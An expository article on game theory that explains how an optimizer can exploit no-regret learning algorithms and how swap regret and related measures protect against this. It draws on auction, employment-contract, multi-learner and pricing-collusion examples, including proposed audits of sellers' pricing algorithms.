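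Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer who knows the payoffs, and knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner, can secure at least its Stackelberg value, less an arbitrarily small amount. The optimizer plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is the learner's only best response. Each time the learner chooses another action, it adds at least a fixed amount to its regret, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that each of the learner's actions is strictly best against some optimizer strategy, which rules out few games.

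The optimizer can't get more than this in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner does nearly as well as it would by best responding to the optimizer's overall mix of moves, so the optimizer earns no more than it would have by committing to that mix. The optimizer also can't get more if the learner has only two actions or has no swap regret, a stronger property than no external regret. But Deng and colleagues found a game with three actions in which the optimizer can do much better than its Stackelberg value against the most common kind of no-regret learner.

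### Two halves of a game

These common learners are mean-based, meaning they almost never play an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below that of another action. Mean-based algorithms include multiplicative weights; follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each action's total payoff before picking the highest; and EXP3, which uses only the payoff of the action it played. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term.

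Here is the game, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell. The learner's small positive payoff for Left is set at 0.01:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give it a payoff of 2, but it can't get this by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 when the learner plays Right, and it always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

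Suppose instead that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner follow the leader. These are the totals that each action would have earned so far, which are all the learner looks at:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
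| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Left |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right since round 506 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | Right |

Mid is the best reply to Bottom from round 501 onwards, but it starts that half with a deficit of 500 points. Mid needs all the remaining rounds to make this up, and meanwhile the learner plays Right. The optimizer earns 2 points in each of 495 rounds, or 990 in total, an average of 0.99 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

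The learner gains 5 points in the first half, loses them in the next five rounds and earns nothing after that, so its total is 0. Against the same opponent moves, always playing Left would have earned −495, and always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0. The learner therefore has zero external regret, which meets the no-regret standard, and it earned exactly its security level.

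But the optimizer played Bottom in all 495 rounds in which the learner played Right. Replacing Right with Mid in those rounds would have earned the learner 495 points. External regret does not reflect this gain because its only comparison with Mid is playing Mid in every round, which would have lost 500 points in the first half.

The optimizer's plan doesn't depend on which mean-based algorithm the learner uses, and the optimizer doesn't need to watch the learner's moves. A real algorithm switches less sharply than follow the leader, though, which lowers the optimizer's payoff considerably in a short game. Against exponential weights with Hartline's learning rate, the same plan earns only about 0.2 a round over 1,000 rounds, because the learner barely distinguishes Left from Right in the first half. Over 100,000 rounds it earns nearly 0.6 a round, and over ten million about 0.9. The theorem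 is about the long run, which takes very many rounds to reach when a payoff difference is as small as 0.01.

### The auction that started this work

Deng and colleagues generalised an auction result from Braverman and colleagues, who studied a seller offering one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 300 on average.

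The seller does better by letting the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that. A mean-based buyer keeps a separate running total for each value it might have:

- With a value of 1, it never loses by bidding 1, so it always does.
- With a value of 1/2, it gains half a point per round while the item is free and then loses half a point per round. Its total reaches zero only at the end, so it buys throughout.
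- With a value of 1/4, it gains a quarter of a point per round and then loses three quarters. It stops buying after round 800.

The seller earns 200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time, for a total of 400. With more bids to choose from and careful timing, the seller can get arbitrarily close to 600, the item's whole value to the buyer, without knowing how likely each value is. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023), Cai, Weinberg and colleagues extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

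Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is obviously absurd only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A buyer who has received 600 free items and then a few expensive ones can't tell whether the high price will last or is a passing anomaly.

Their auction is also odd, as they acknowledge, because it works by luring the buyer into bidding above its value. In ordinary formats, such as those where the winner pays its own bid, a buyer never has a reason to do that. A seller limited to such formats can still beat the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later, which earns 350 in the same example. This is closer to real advertising auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders on Microsoft's Bing search engine behave much like no-regret learners, and note that search engines don't usually publish how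 they set minimum bids.

### How swap regret closes the gap

Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of each action with the best substitute for that action, which can differ between actions. In the worked game, the best replacement for Right is Mid, which gains 495 points, and no replacement for Left gains anything. The swap regret is therefore 495, although the external regret is zero.

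A learner with only two actions can't have this problem. Replacing one action with the other wherever it occurs is the same as playing the other throughout, and external regret already measures the gain from that. Swapping the two actions gains the sum of what the two replacements gain separately, so if neither gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, their sum doesn't either.

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run from a learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer used some mix of Top and Bottom. Right must have been close to a best response to that mix, or the learner would have had swap regret. So in these rounds the optimizer did no better than if it had committed to the mix and the learner had best-responded,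 which earns at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for every other action, so the limit holds for the whole game. Such a learner is non-manipulable, because the optimizer gains nothing by varying its strategy over time.

Hartline describes a method, due to Blum and Mansour, for turning any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays its action:

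1. Every copy recommends a mixture of actions.
2. The learner looks for a mixture that reproduces itself. If it picks a copy at random according to this mixture and follows the copy's advice, it ends up playing each action with the same probabilities. For example, if copy A recommends action A 90% of the time and copy B recommends action A 30% of the time, the learner plays A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.
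3. After the round, each copy records what every action would have earned, weighted by the probability that the learner played that copy's own action.

In the worked game, the copy for Right has almost no record of the first 500 rounds, because the learner was playing Left. When the learner switches to Right, this copy records that Mid earns 1 against Bottom and Right earns 0, so it soon recommends Mid. The optimizer then gets −2 points a round instead of the 2 it expected.

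Braverman and colleagues found a similar repair for their buyer. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer also compares its results with those it would have had by bidding as if the item were worth only 1/4, a policy that stopped buying at round 800. Against a buyer who makes all such comparisons, the seller can't do better than the best fixed price.

### What the repair costs

The main drawback is that the learner needs more rounds. With *k* actions, the best bound Hartline gives for this method is 2*h*√(*k* ln *k* / *n*) per round, so the learner needs *k* times as many rounds as before to reach the same bound. For an agent choosing among 100 possible bids, a guarantee that took 1,000 rounds would take 100,000. The learner also has to run 100 copies of its algorithm and find the self-reproducing mixture in every round.

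Even a learner with low swap regret can leave the optimizer with a large advantage for a while. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the optimizer plays Up half the time and the learner stays on Left, the optimizer earns 0.5 a round, while the learner's regret is only 0.005 a round. For a learner tuned to payoffs of up to 1, the bound rules out regret of that size only after about 220,000 rounds.

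The guarantee limits the optimizer's gain but not the learner's loss. In Chicken, for example, a learner with no swap regret still yields to an optimizer that always dares. The theorem also covers only games between one optimizer and one learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an optimizer can still manipulate two no-swap-regret learners jointly.

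### When it pays to be manipulable

A learner that an opponent can manipulate does not always end up worse off. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, studied an employer who pays a worker only when a project succeeds. In their example, success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
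|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

With a fixed payment for success, the employer earns at most 1/3 a round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. The employer can earn more if the worker is a mean-based learner. For the first 600 rounds, the employer pays slightly over 2/3 for each success, and the worker makes a full effort. Then the employer stops paying. By then, "some effort" would have earned the worker a total of 100 points, and that total falls by only 1/6 of a point per round, so the worker keeps making some effort without pay until the end. The employer earns 500 in total, 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, while the worker ends with about zero.

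This exploits the worker, who would have done better with no swap regret if the employer had then settled on a fixed payment of 2/3. But Guruganesh and colleagues proved that in a substantial set of other contract problems, both sides earn more under the employer's best varying contract than under the best fixed one, in some cases many times more. The prospect of free work later can give the employer a reason to pay generously at first, which gets more work done overall. A worker with no swap regret prevents this, because the employer then has no reason to offer anything except the best fixed contract.

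Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, looked for a general way to compare learning algorithms when the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the optimizer then plays the sequence of moves that is best for itself. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every optimizer and clearly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

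Each algorithm has a "menu", which contains every long-run pattern of play that an optimizer could bring about against it. A pattern gives the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs. In the worked game, the optimizer chose a pattern with Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 0.5%, and Bottom and Right in 49.5%. This pattern is on the menu of a mean-based learner but not on that of a learner with no swap regret.

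All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, so an optimizer has no reason to care which of them it faces. Every other no-regret algorithm offers at least the patterns on this menu, and whether any extra ones help or hurt the learner depends on what the optimizer wants.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights and its relatives are not, at least in large classes of games, where some other algorithm dominates them. But the dominating algorithm is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm, and there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms. So the theory gives a good reason to avoid the standard algorithms against a strategic opponent, but it doesn't single out a replacement. The researchers suggest starting from the smallest menu and adding patterns that the learner expects to benefit from. A worker who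 is fairly sure what the employer wants could add the patterns that are good for both.

### Limits on the exploiter

All of these plans depend on timing. If the worker's job ended after 600 rounds, the employer would have earned no more than under the best fixed contract. If it ran to 2,400 rounds, the worker would stop making any effort halfway through, and the employer would average about 0.21 a round instead of 1/3. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that when the employer knows only a range for the final round, a wider range reduces the advantage it can guarantee. Some advantage always remains, but keeping the end date uncertain is a simple defence that doesn't require the learner to know the date.

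The optimizer also has to find a good plan. A mean-based learner's next move depends only on each action's total payoff so far, so Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's problem as steering a point through a space with one dimension per action. Which region the point is in depends on which action has the highest total. The best route is easy to see in the worked game, but they could not say how to compute one in general.

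Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any efficient algorithm for planning against multiplicative weights must in some games fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game, so an algorithm that quickly found good plans could also quickly find good tours.

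This offers limited comfort to anyone running such a learner. The theorem covers only nearly optimal plans in the hardest games, where the number of actions grows with the length of the game. An exploiter may settle for a plan that beats the Stackelberg value, and the two-step plans above were found without a computer. Assos and colleagues also list cases that researchers have solved efficiently, including auctions, contracts and games with two actions on each side.

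The results so far assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs, but in practice it may not. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that without this knowledge it can't guarantee itself even its Stackelberg value. They constructed two games with the same payoffs for the optimizer and different ones for the learner. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of that value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games, even if the optimizer knows that these are the only possibilities. If it knew which game it was in, it could easily steer the learner. But a no-regret learner can hide this by making some misleading moves, provided that the resulting regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

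That protection comes from the optimizer's ignorance of the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues also showed how an optimizer can work out the payoffs if it knows enough about the rule, in two cases:

- The learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The optimizer, who also has two actions, tries a mixture and sees which way the learner moves. By repeatedly halving the range, it finds the mixture at which the learner is indifferent, to within about a thousandth after ten steps.
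- The learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient-like rules, with a known formula and known step sizes. The optimizer plays each of its actions many times and calculates from the learner's shifts what payoffs must have caused them. Random noise in the learner's updates, even if the learner adds it on purpose, only means that the optimizer needs more observations.

In both cases, the optimizer then commits to a strategy that leaves a small margin for error in its estimate. Both methods assume the optimizer can see the probabilities the learner assigns to its moves, not just the moves themselves, which would make the methods harder to use in practice. Still, a developer trying to protect a learner by hiding its payoffs would also have to hide its update rule, and many systems use published algorithms with standard settings.

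### Exploiters with advice about the learner

An optimizer might also get information from outside the game, for example from a model trained on the learner's past behaviour. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) considered two kinds of such information: a simulator that predicts the learner's next strategy from the history of play, and an estimate of the learner's payoffs.

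Handina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds an optimizer needs to find a nearly optimal commitment can grow exponentially with its number of actions. This is probably because a mean-based learner responds to the average of everything it has seen, so each new experiment has to outweigh all the previous ones. If each experiment doubled the length of the game, twenty of them would take about a million rounds. With an accurate simulator of the learner, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, even counting those played against the simulator.

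The same earlier work found that an optimizer can quickly work out how a learner with no swap regret responds, even without a simulator. No swap regret therefore stops the optimizer from getting more than its Stackelberg value, but also helps it reach that value sooner.

Advice can be wrong, so Handina and colleagues asked whether an optimizer can use it safely. Ideally, the optimizer would earn close to its Stackelberg value when the advice is good and have no regret when the advice is bad. In games with two actions on each side, it can do both by testing the advice. In one of their examples, the optimizer's first action always gives it 0 points, and its second gives it 1 point if the learner chooses its own first action and −10 otherwise. The learner chooses its first action only if the optimizer plays its own first action at least two thirds of the time. The advice puts this threshold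 at 0.7. The optimizer can try playing its first action with probability 0.65 and then 0.75, see that the learner responds differently, and conclude that the true threshold lies between them. While testing 0.65, the optimizer loses an average of 3.5 points a round.

In larger games, no method can achieve both aims against every no-regret learner, because some learners can steer the optimizer away from the strategies that would show whether the advice was good. The optimizer can check the advice against learners that keep their regret low in every stretch of the game, but in some games this takes about as long as finding the best commitment without advice.

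Handina and colleagues therefore aimed for less. If the optimizer knows roughly how much regret the learner can build up over any stretch of play, it can try the advice and return to ordinary no-regret play if the results are poor. It then does at least as well as in some outcome that two no-regret learners could have reached together, and it does better against some learners when the advice is good. They tested this in a simulation of park rangers and elephant poachers, with the rangers as the optimizer. The rangers gained from advice that gave the poachers' true payoffs. When the payoffs were wrong, they dropped the advice and went back to the safer algorithm.

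## Several protected learners, and games with hidden information

Many sellers in an online marketplace may run pricing algorithms, while its owner sees everyone's data and sets the rules. Having no swap regret protects a single learner from manipulation, but Collina, Fullerton, Liu and Weinberg proved in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that it does not always protect several learners as a group.

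### How an optimizer manipulates two protected learners

In their example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns a point if it matches the optimizer's move, and the optimizer earns a point if the learners' moves differ. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method with exponential weights, so each has no swap regret whatever the others do.

The learners see the same optimizer moves and run the same algorithm, so in any round they have the same probability *p* of playing 1. But they draw their moves independently, so they disagree with probability

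2*p*(1 − *p*) = 1/2 − 2(*p* − 1/2)².

This is highest, at 1/2, when *p* is 1/2, so the optimizer does best by keeping both learners undecided. It can do this by playing 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The counts of 0s and 1s then never differ by more than one, so the learners have almost nothing to learn. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate used in the proof, *p* stays between 0.4975 and 0.5025, and the optimizer earns almost exactly half a point a round.

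Even a fair coin does worse than alternating, because its counts drift apart by chance. After 10,000 flips, one side is often 100 ahead. Each learner then plays that side about 62% of the time, and they disagree in only about 47% of rounds. A biased coin makes the imbalance larger. The proof establishes a gap of only about 0.00001 points a round between alternating and the best fixed strategy, though an approximate calculation puts it nearer 0.015. Either way, the gap does not shrink as the game gets longer.

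The single-learner proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action and treats the optimizer's moves in each group as a fixed commitment. That doesn't work with two learners because the optimizer's payoff depends on the combination of their moves, and neither learner's swap regret measures how its moves combine with the other's.

This manipulation does not lower the learners' payoffs, since each matches the optimizer half of the time against either strategy. Learners are jointly non-manipulable if the optimizer gains nothing by varying its strategy against the whole group. Collina and colleagues value this property mainly because it simplifies the game. Sellers would not have to predict the changing behaviour of an owner who knows more than they do.

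### A shared coin, and a repair without one

The problem would disappear if the learners shared a source of randomness that the optimizer could not see. They could then act as a single player and use the methods that already work for one learner. In the example, both could follow the same coin flip. Each would still match the optimizer half the time, but they would never disagree. If the optimizer saw the coin, it would know both moves before choosing its own.

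Competing sellers may not trust each other enough to share a coin, and regulators often restrict what competitors can tell each other. Collina and colleagues therefore designed algorithms for learners who randomise separately. The algorithms steer average play towards a target set, which contains every outcome where the optimizer keeps to one strategy and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, along with mixtures of such outcomes. In each round, every learner does the following:

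1. It works out from the optimizer's past moves how far average play has strayed from the target, and in what direction.
2. It sets up an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs and the optimizer earns more by pushing play further in that direction.
3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of this game and plays its own part in it.

The learners agree in advance on a rule for choosing among several equilibria, so they all compute the same one. In the imaginary game, the optimizer already exerts as much influence as it can, so the real optimizer cannot exert more. After *T* rounds, average play is within √(2/*T*) of the target, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

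The optimizer might still have to vary its strategy to reach its favourite outcome in the target set. To remove this incentive to vary, the learners use an opening phase to measure how often the optimizer plays one particular action. This frequency encodes an outcome on an agreed list, and the learners play their part in that outcome as long as the optimizer keeps to the matching strategy. The optimizer can then get any outcome on the list with a fixed strategy.

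An optimizer can still earn a lot against non-manipulable learners. In the matching example, both learners are indifferent when the optimizer flips a fair coin, so one always playing 0 and the other always playing 1 is a Nash equilibrium between them. Under the repaired algorithms, an optimizer can bring this about with a nearly fair coin and earn close to 1 point a round, twice what it earned by manipulating the original learners. The repair removes the reward for changing strategy, in this case by increasing what the optimizer can earn from a fixed one.

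The learners also have to know one another's payoffs, but they don't need to know the optimizer's. Competing sellers might find it as hard to share their profit figures as to share the result of a coin flip.

### Why the repair is expensive

Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is manageable for two sellers with a few prices each, but the time required by known general methods can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Collina and colleagues proved that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general.

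In their argument, the optimizer can profit from any departure from equilibrium. Suppose two learners play matching pennies, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. The optimizer cannot affect their payoffs, but it sees their current probabilities and can pick either learner and any alternative strategy for it. The optimizer then earns whatever that learner would have gained by switching. If the matcher plays heads 60% of the time and the other learner plays heads half the time, the other learner could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by always playing tails. By picking that switch, the optimizer earns 0.1 in that round.

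It gets a positive payoff unless the learners are exactly at equilibrium. Learners whose strategies circle around fifty-fifty, with only the averages converging, would keep giving it one. To hold its average payoff near zero, the learners must be close to equilibrium in most rounds. Anyone could then find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game by running the learners on that game and picking a round at random, repeating this a few times in case a chosen round is far from equilibrium.

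An efficient algorithm that gave every group of learners both low regret and joint non-manipulability would therefore also find Nash equilibria efficiently. Finding them is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists. The result does not rule out efficient methods for particular kinds of game. Researchers had already found some for repeated single-item auctions, but these rely on the structure of the auction and on the seller wanting revenue.

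### If one learner leaves the scheme

A seller might agree to the scheme and then use another algorithm, so Collina and colleagues added a test. Each learner occasionally plays a random action, estimates what its actions earn, and compares the results with what it would expect if everyone complied. If the difference is too large to be chance, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary algorithm with no swap regret that uses only its own payoffs.

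Each learner that follows this procedure therefore keeps its individual protection, even if all the others defect. Joint non-manipulability, however, holds only if every learner complies. The test does not identify the defector, and it may miss changes that do not affect the learner's regret.

The extra protection makes learning slow. In a game of 10,000 rounds, each learner plays at random 10% of the time. One term in the bound on average regret shrinks only at a rate of 1/log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving it requires squaring the number of rounds, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The learners must also know in advance how long the game will last.

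### Private information breaks the single-learner guarantee

Even a single learner with no swap regret can lose its protection if it has private information. For example, a bidder in an auction knows how much it values the item, but the seller does not. Games like this are called Bayesian games, and the private information is called the player's type.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that the natural approach of running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type can fail. In their example, an item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price, which is 0 or 1. The seller's best fixed strategy is to set the price to 1 in a quarter of the rounds, which earns 300 over 1,200 rounds.

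Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1, as in Braverman and colleagues' auction. A mean-based buyer again buys in every round when its value is 1/2 but stops after round 800 when its value is 1/4, so the seller earns 400.

Each of the buyer's two algorithms has only two actions, buying and not buying, so it has no swap regret. At a value of 1/2, for example, the buyer's total gain is zero, the same as if it had never bought.

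We can see the mistake by looking at complete plans, which specify an action for every type. In the last 400 rounds, the price was always 1, and the buyer's plan was to buy only when its value for the item was 1/2. Never buying would have saved half a point in each of about 200 rounds, or about 100 points in total.

Separate algorithms still offer some protection. Mansour and colleagues proved that the seller can't earn more in the long run than it would if it knew the buyer's value and committed to a separate strategy for each type. In this example, that limit is 450.

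### What profile swap regret adds

The obvious fix is to treat every plan as an action and run an algorithm with no swap regret over all of them. This works, but with ten types and ten possible bids there are ten billion plans. Games with a sequence of moves have the same problem. A plan for poker must include an action for every hand after every series of bets.

Ordinary swap regret also does not specify which plans to count. A buyer who buys half of the time at each value could be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or "buy only at the high value" with "buy only at the low value". Both mixtures produce the same behaviour at each value, but replacing one plan with another has different effects in the two cases.

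Mansour and colleagues proposed polytope swap regret, which uses the breakdown into plans most favourable to the learner in each round. A learner that keeps it low holds the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, but their method for doing so takes time that grows with the number of plans. They also considered linear swap regret, which allows only replacements that a linear formula can describe. Keeping this low is not enough. In a small game they found by computer search, the optimizer earned 0.7575 a round against a learner with low linear swap regret, above its Stackelberg value of 0.74.

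Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a measure that fits the problem exactly. Profile swap regret breaks down the average pattern of play over the whole game instead of each round's move. It writes this pattern as a mixture of parts. In part *k*, which has weight λₖ, the learner uses one strategy *x*ₖ and the optimizer uses one strategy *y*ₖ. Over *T* rounds, the regret of the mixture is

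*T* × the sum over *k* of λₖ × (best possible payoff against *y*ₖ − payoff of *x*ₖ against *y*ₖ).

Many mixtures can produce the same pattern, and profile swap regret is the smallest value that any of them gives.

If the learner's profile swap regret is zero, the average play can be split into parts, in each of which the learner best responds to a fixed strategy. The optimizer earns at most its Stackelberg value in each part, and so in the whole game. In the buyer example, no such split exists, because the seller earned more than 300, the most it could have earned under one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved the converse, that any algorithm without low profile swap regret can be manipulated by some optimizer.

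Their algorithm keeps total profile swap regret over *T* rounds to the order of √*T*, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Each round takes computing time polynomial in *T* and the size of the game's compact description, which can be far smaller than the list of plans.

Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, but the learner can keep this regret low without calculating it. It starts with a list of requirements for its play that includes all the necessary ones and some impossible ones. Whenever it finds a requirement that no move could satisfy, it removes it from the list. An auditor who has only a record of past play can't use this method, so verifying the algorithm would be easier than checking its results.

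*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes another method for controlling profile swap regret. In each round, the learner solves a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent, which can be done efficiently. The repair for several learners is similar, but it has to solve a harder kind of game because the learners can't coordinate their random choices.

The theory of profile swap regret covers only two players and requires the learner to see the optimizer's strategy after each round. A bidder may learn only what each of its possible bids would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a learner with only this information needs low polytope swap regret to be non-manipulable in every such game, which brings back the problem of the huge number of plans.

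### When several learners leave the optimizer worse off

Facing several learners can also hurt the optimizer. Against one no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure roughly its Stackelberg value by committing to a strategy. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, showed that this fails against two learners, where the Stackelberg value assumes that they respond to the commitment by playing a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

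In one example, the first learner chooses Top or Bottom and the second chooses Left or Right. Each learner gets 1 at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action and gets 1 at Bottom-Right and 0 at Top-Left. If the learners start at Top-Left, neither has any regret, so they can stay there forever. The optimizer then gets 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the equilibrium it prefers.

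The guarantee still fails if we assume the worst equilibrium instead. In a second version, the optimizer gets 1 at Top-Right, −1 at Bottom-Left and 0 otherwise, so every equilibrium between the learners gives it 0. But learners with no regret can cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3. D'Andrea chose how the learners break ties to produce this cycle, so the example shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is common.

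If both learners have no swap regret, the optimizer is still guaranteed a minimum payoff, though a lower one. D'Andrea calls this minimum the correlated Stackelberg value. It is calculated by assuming that the learners respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play that leaves no learner with any swap regret. In the second example, this value is −1/3, exactly what the optimizer gets against the cycling learners.

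## Pricing algorithms and the test for competitive behaviour

A learner with no swap regret is safe from manipulation by a single opponent. Some economists and computer scientists want to use the same property to protect buyers, who are not players in the game. They propose auditing the data from each seller's pricing program for low swap regret. If every seller passes, prices should be close to competitive. In a market with two sellers, the protection can fail if only one meets the standard.

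### Why competition should lower prices

In Bertrand competition, the simplest model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each picks a price in steps of 0.01, up to 1, the most a buyer will pay. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and sellers with equal prices share it. A monopolist would charge 1. If two sellers both charge 1, each earns 0.5 a round on average, but either could earn 0.99 by charging 0.99. The other would then do best to charge 0.98, and so on down. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that no Nash equilibrium of a single round includes a price more than two steps above zero, which here is 0.02.

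Most competing products differ a little, so a seller can charge slightly more than its rival and keep some customers. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example in which one seller has a cost of 0.1 and the other 0.2, and a buyer's values for the two products are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers would earn more in total at 0.60 and 0.66. But at those prices the low-cost seller earns about 0.171 a round and could earn 0.177 by cutting its price to 0.52 if its rival stayed at 0.66.

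### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

That temptation is weaker if a rival will respond to the cut. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete on price, with each program remembering the previous round. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the programs learned to cut their prices when a rival did and then slowly raise them again. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so a regulator who inspected the source code would find no intention to collude, as Hartline points out.

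Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain through rewards and punishments. On this view, if prices are high without any threat of punishment, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit. A rule against threats would then protect buyers from high prices as long as every seller maximised its profit.

Researchers disagree about how much the Q-learning experiments show. Den Boer and colleagues (2022), quoted by Hartline and colleagues, found too little evidence that Q-learning programs systematically learn to collude. Sellers may sometimes appear to collude just because they use the same program. Hansen and colleagues (2021) showed that two identical programs without randomness always try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it could earn by undercutting the other.

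### The proposed audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang would judge sellers by their data instead of their code. They call a seller competitive if its swap regret (or "calibrated regret") shrinks towards zero. Such a seller charges roughly the most profitable price given what the others charge, and it can meet this standard however the others behave. Sellers may still raise prices together for innocent reasons, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher.

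External regret would be too weak a test. Suppose the low-cost seller in the example can tell which buyers value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it has swap regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that the problem remains even without private information. They constructed a market in which one seller can lead a mean-based rival to charge above the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has external regret in the long run.

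For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the probabilities with which the program chose among its possible prices. The hard part is to work out what the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every price. If the program had a 5% chance of posting a price and did post it, the auditor multiplies the sales by 20. In rounds where the program could have posted that price but didn't, the auditor counts zero. These errors cancel out on average.
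2. For each price the seller used, find the substitute that would have added the most profit, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat this for every production cost that the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for sampling error and compare the result with a threshold.

The 2024 version required sellers to give every price some chance of being posted in every round. With ten prices and a minimum chance of 1% each, a seller could comply by pricing at random in 10% of rounds. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices that had no chance of being posted, the auditor instead makes the assumption least favourable to the seller that fits the data. Since a higher price never increases sales, the auditor assumes that such a price would have sold as much as the next lower price that had a chance. If no lower price had a chance, the auditor assumes that every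 buyer would have bought.

This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose the low-cost seller always charges the competitive price of 0.50 and earns about 0.16 a round. The auditor has to assume that the seller could have sold to everyone at 0.45 and earned 0.35, so the seller fails the test. To pass, it would have to try some lower prices.

The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and gives every price it might use at least a 5% chance. For a target regret of 5% of the highest price and 95% confidence, the 2025 theorem requires about 290 million rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues say the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

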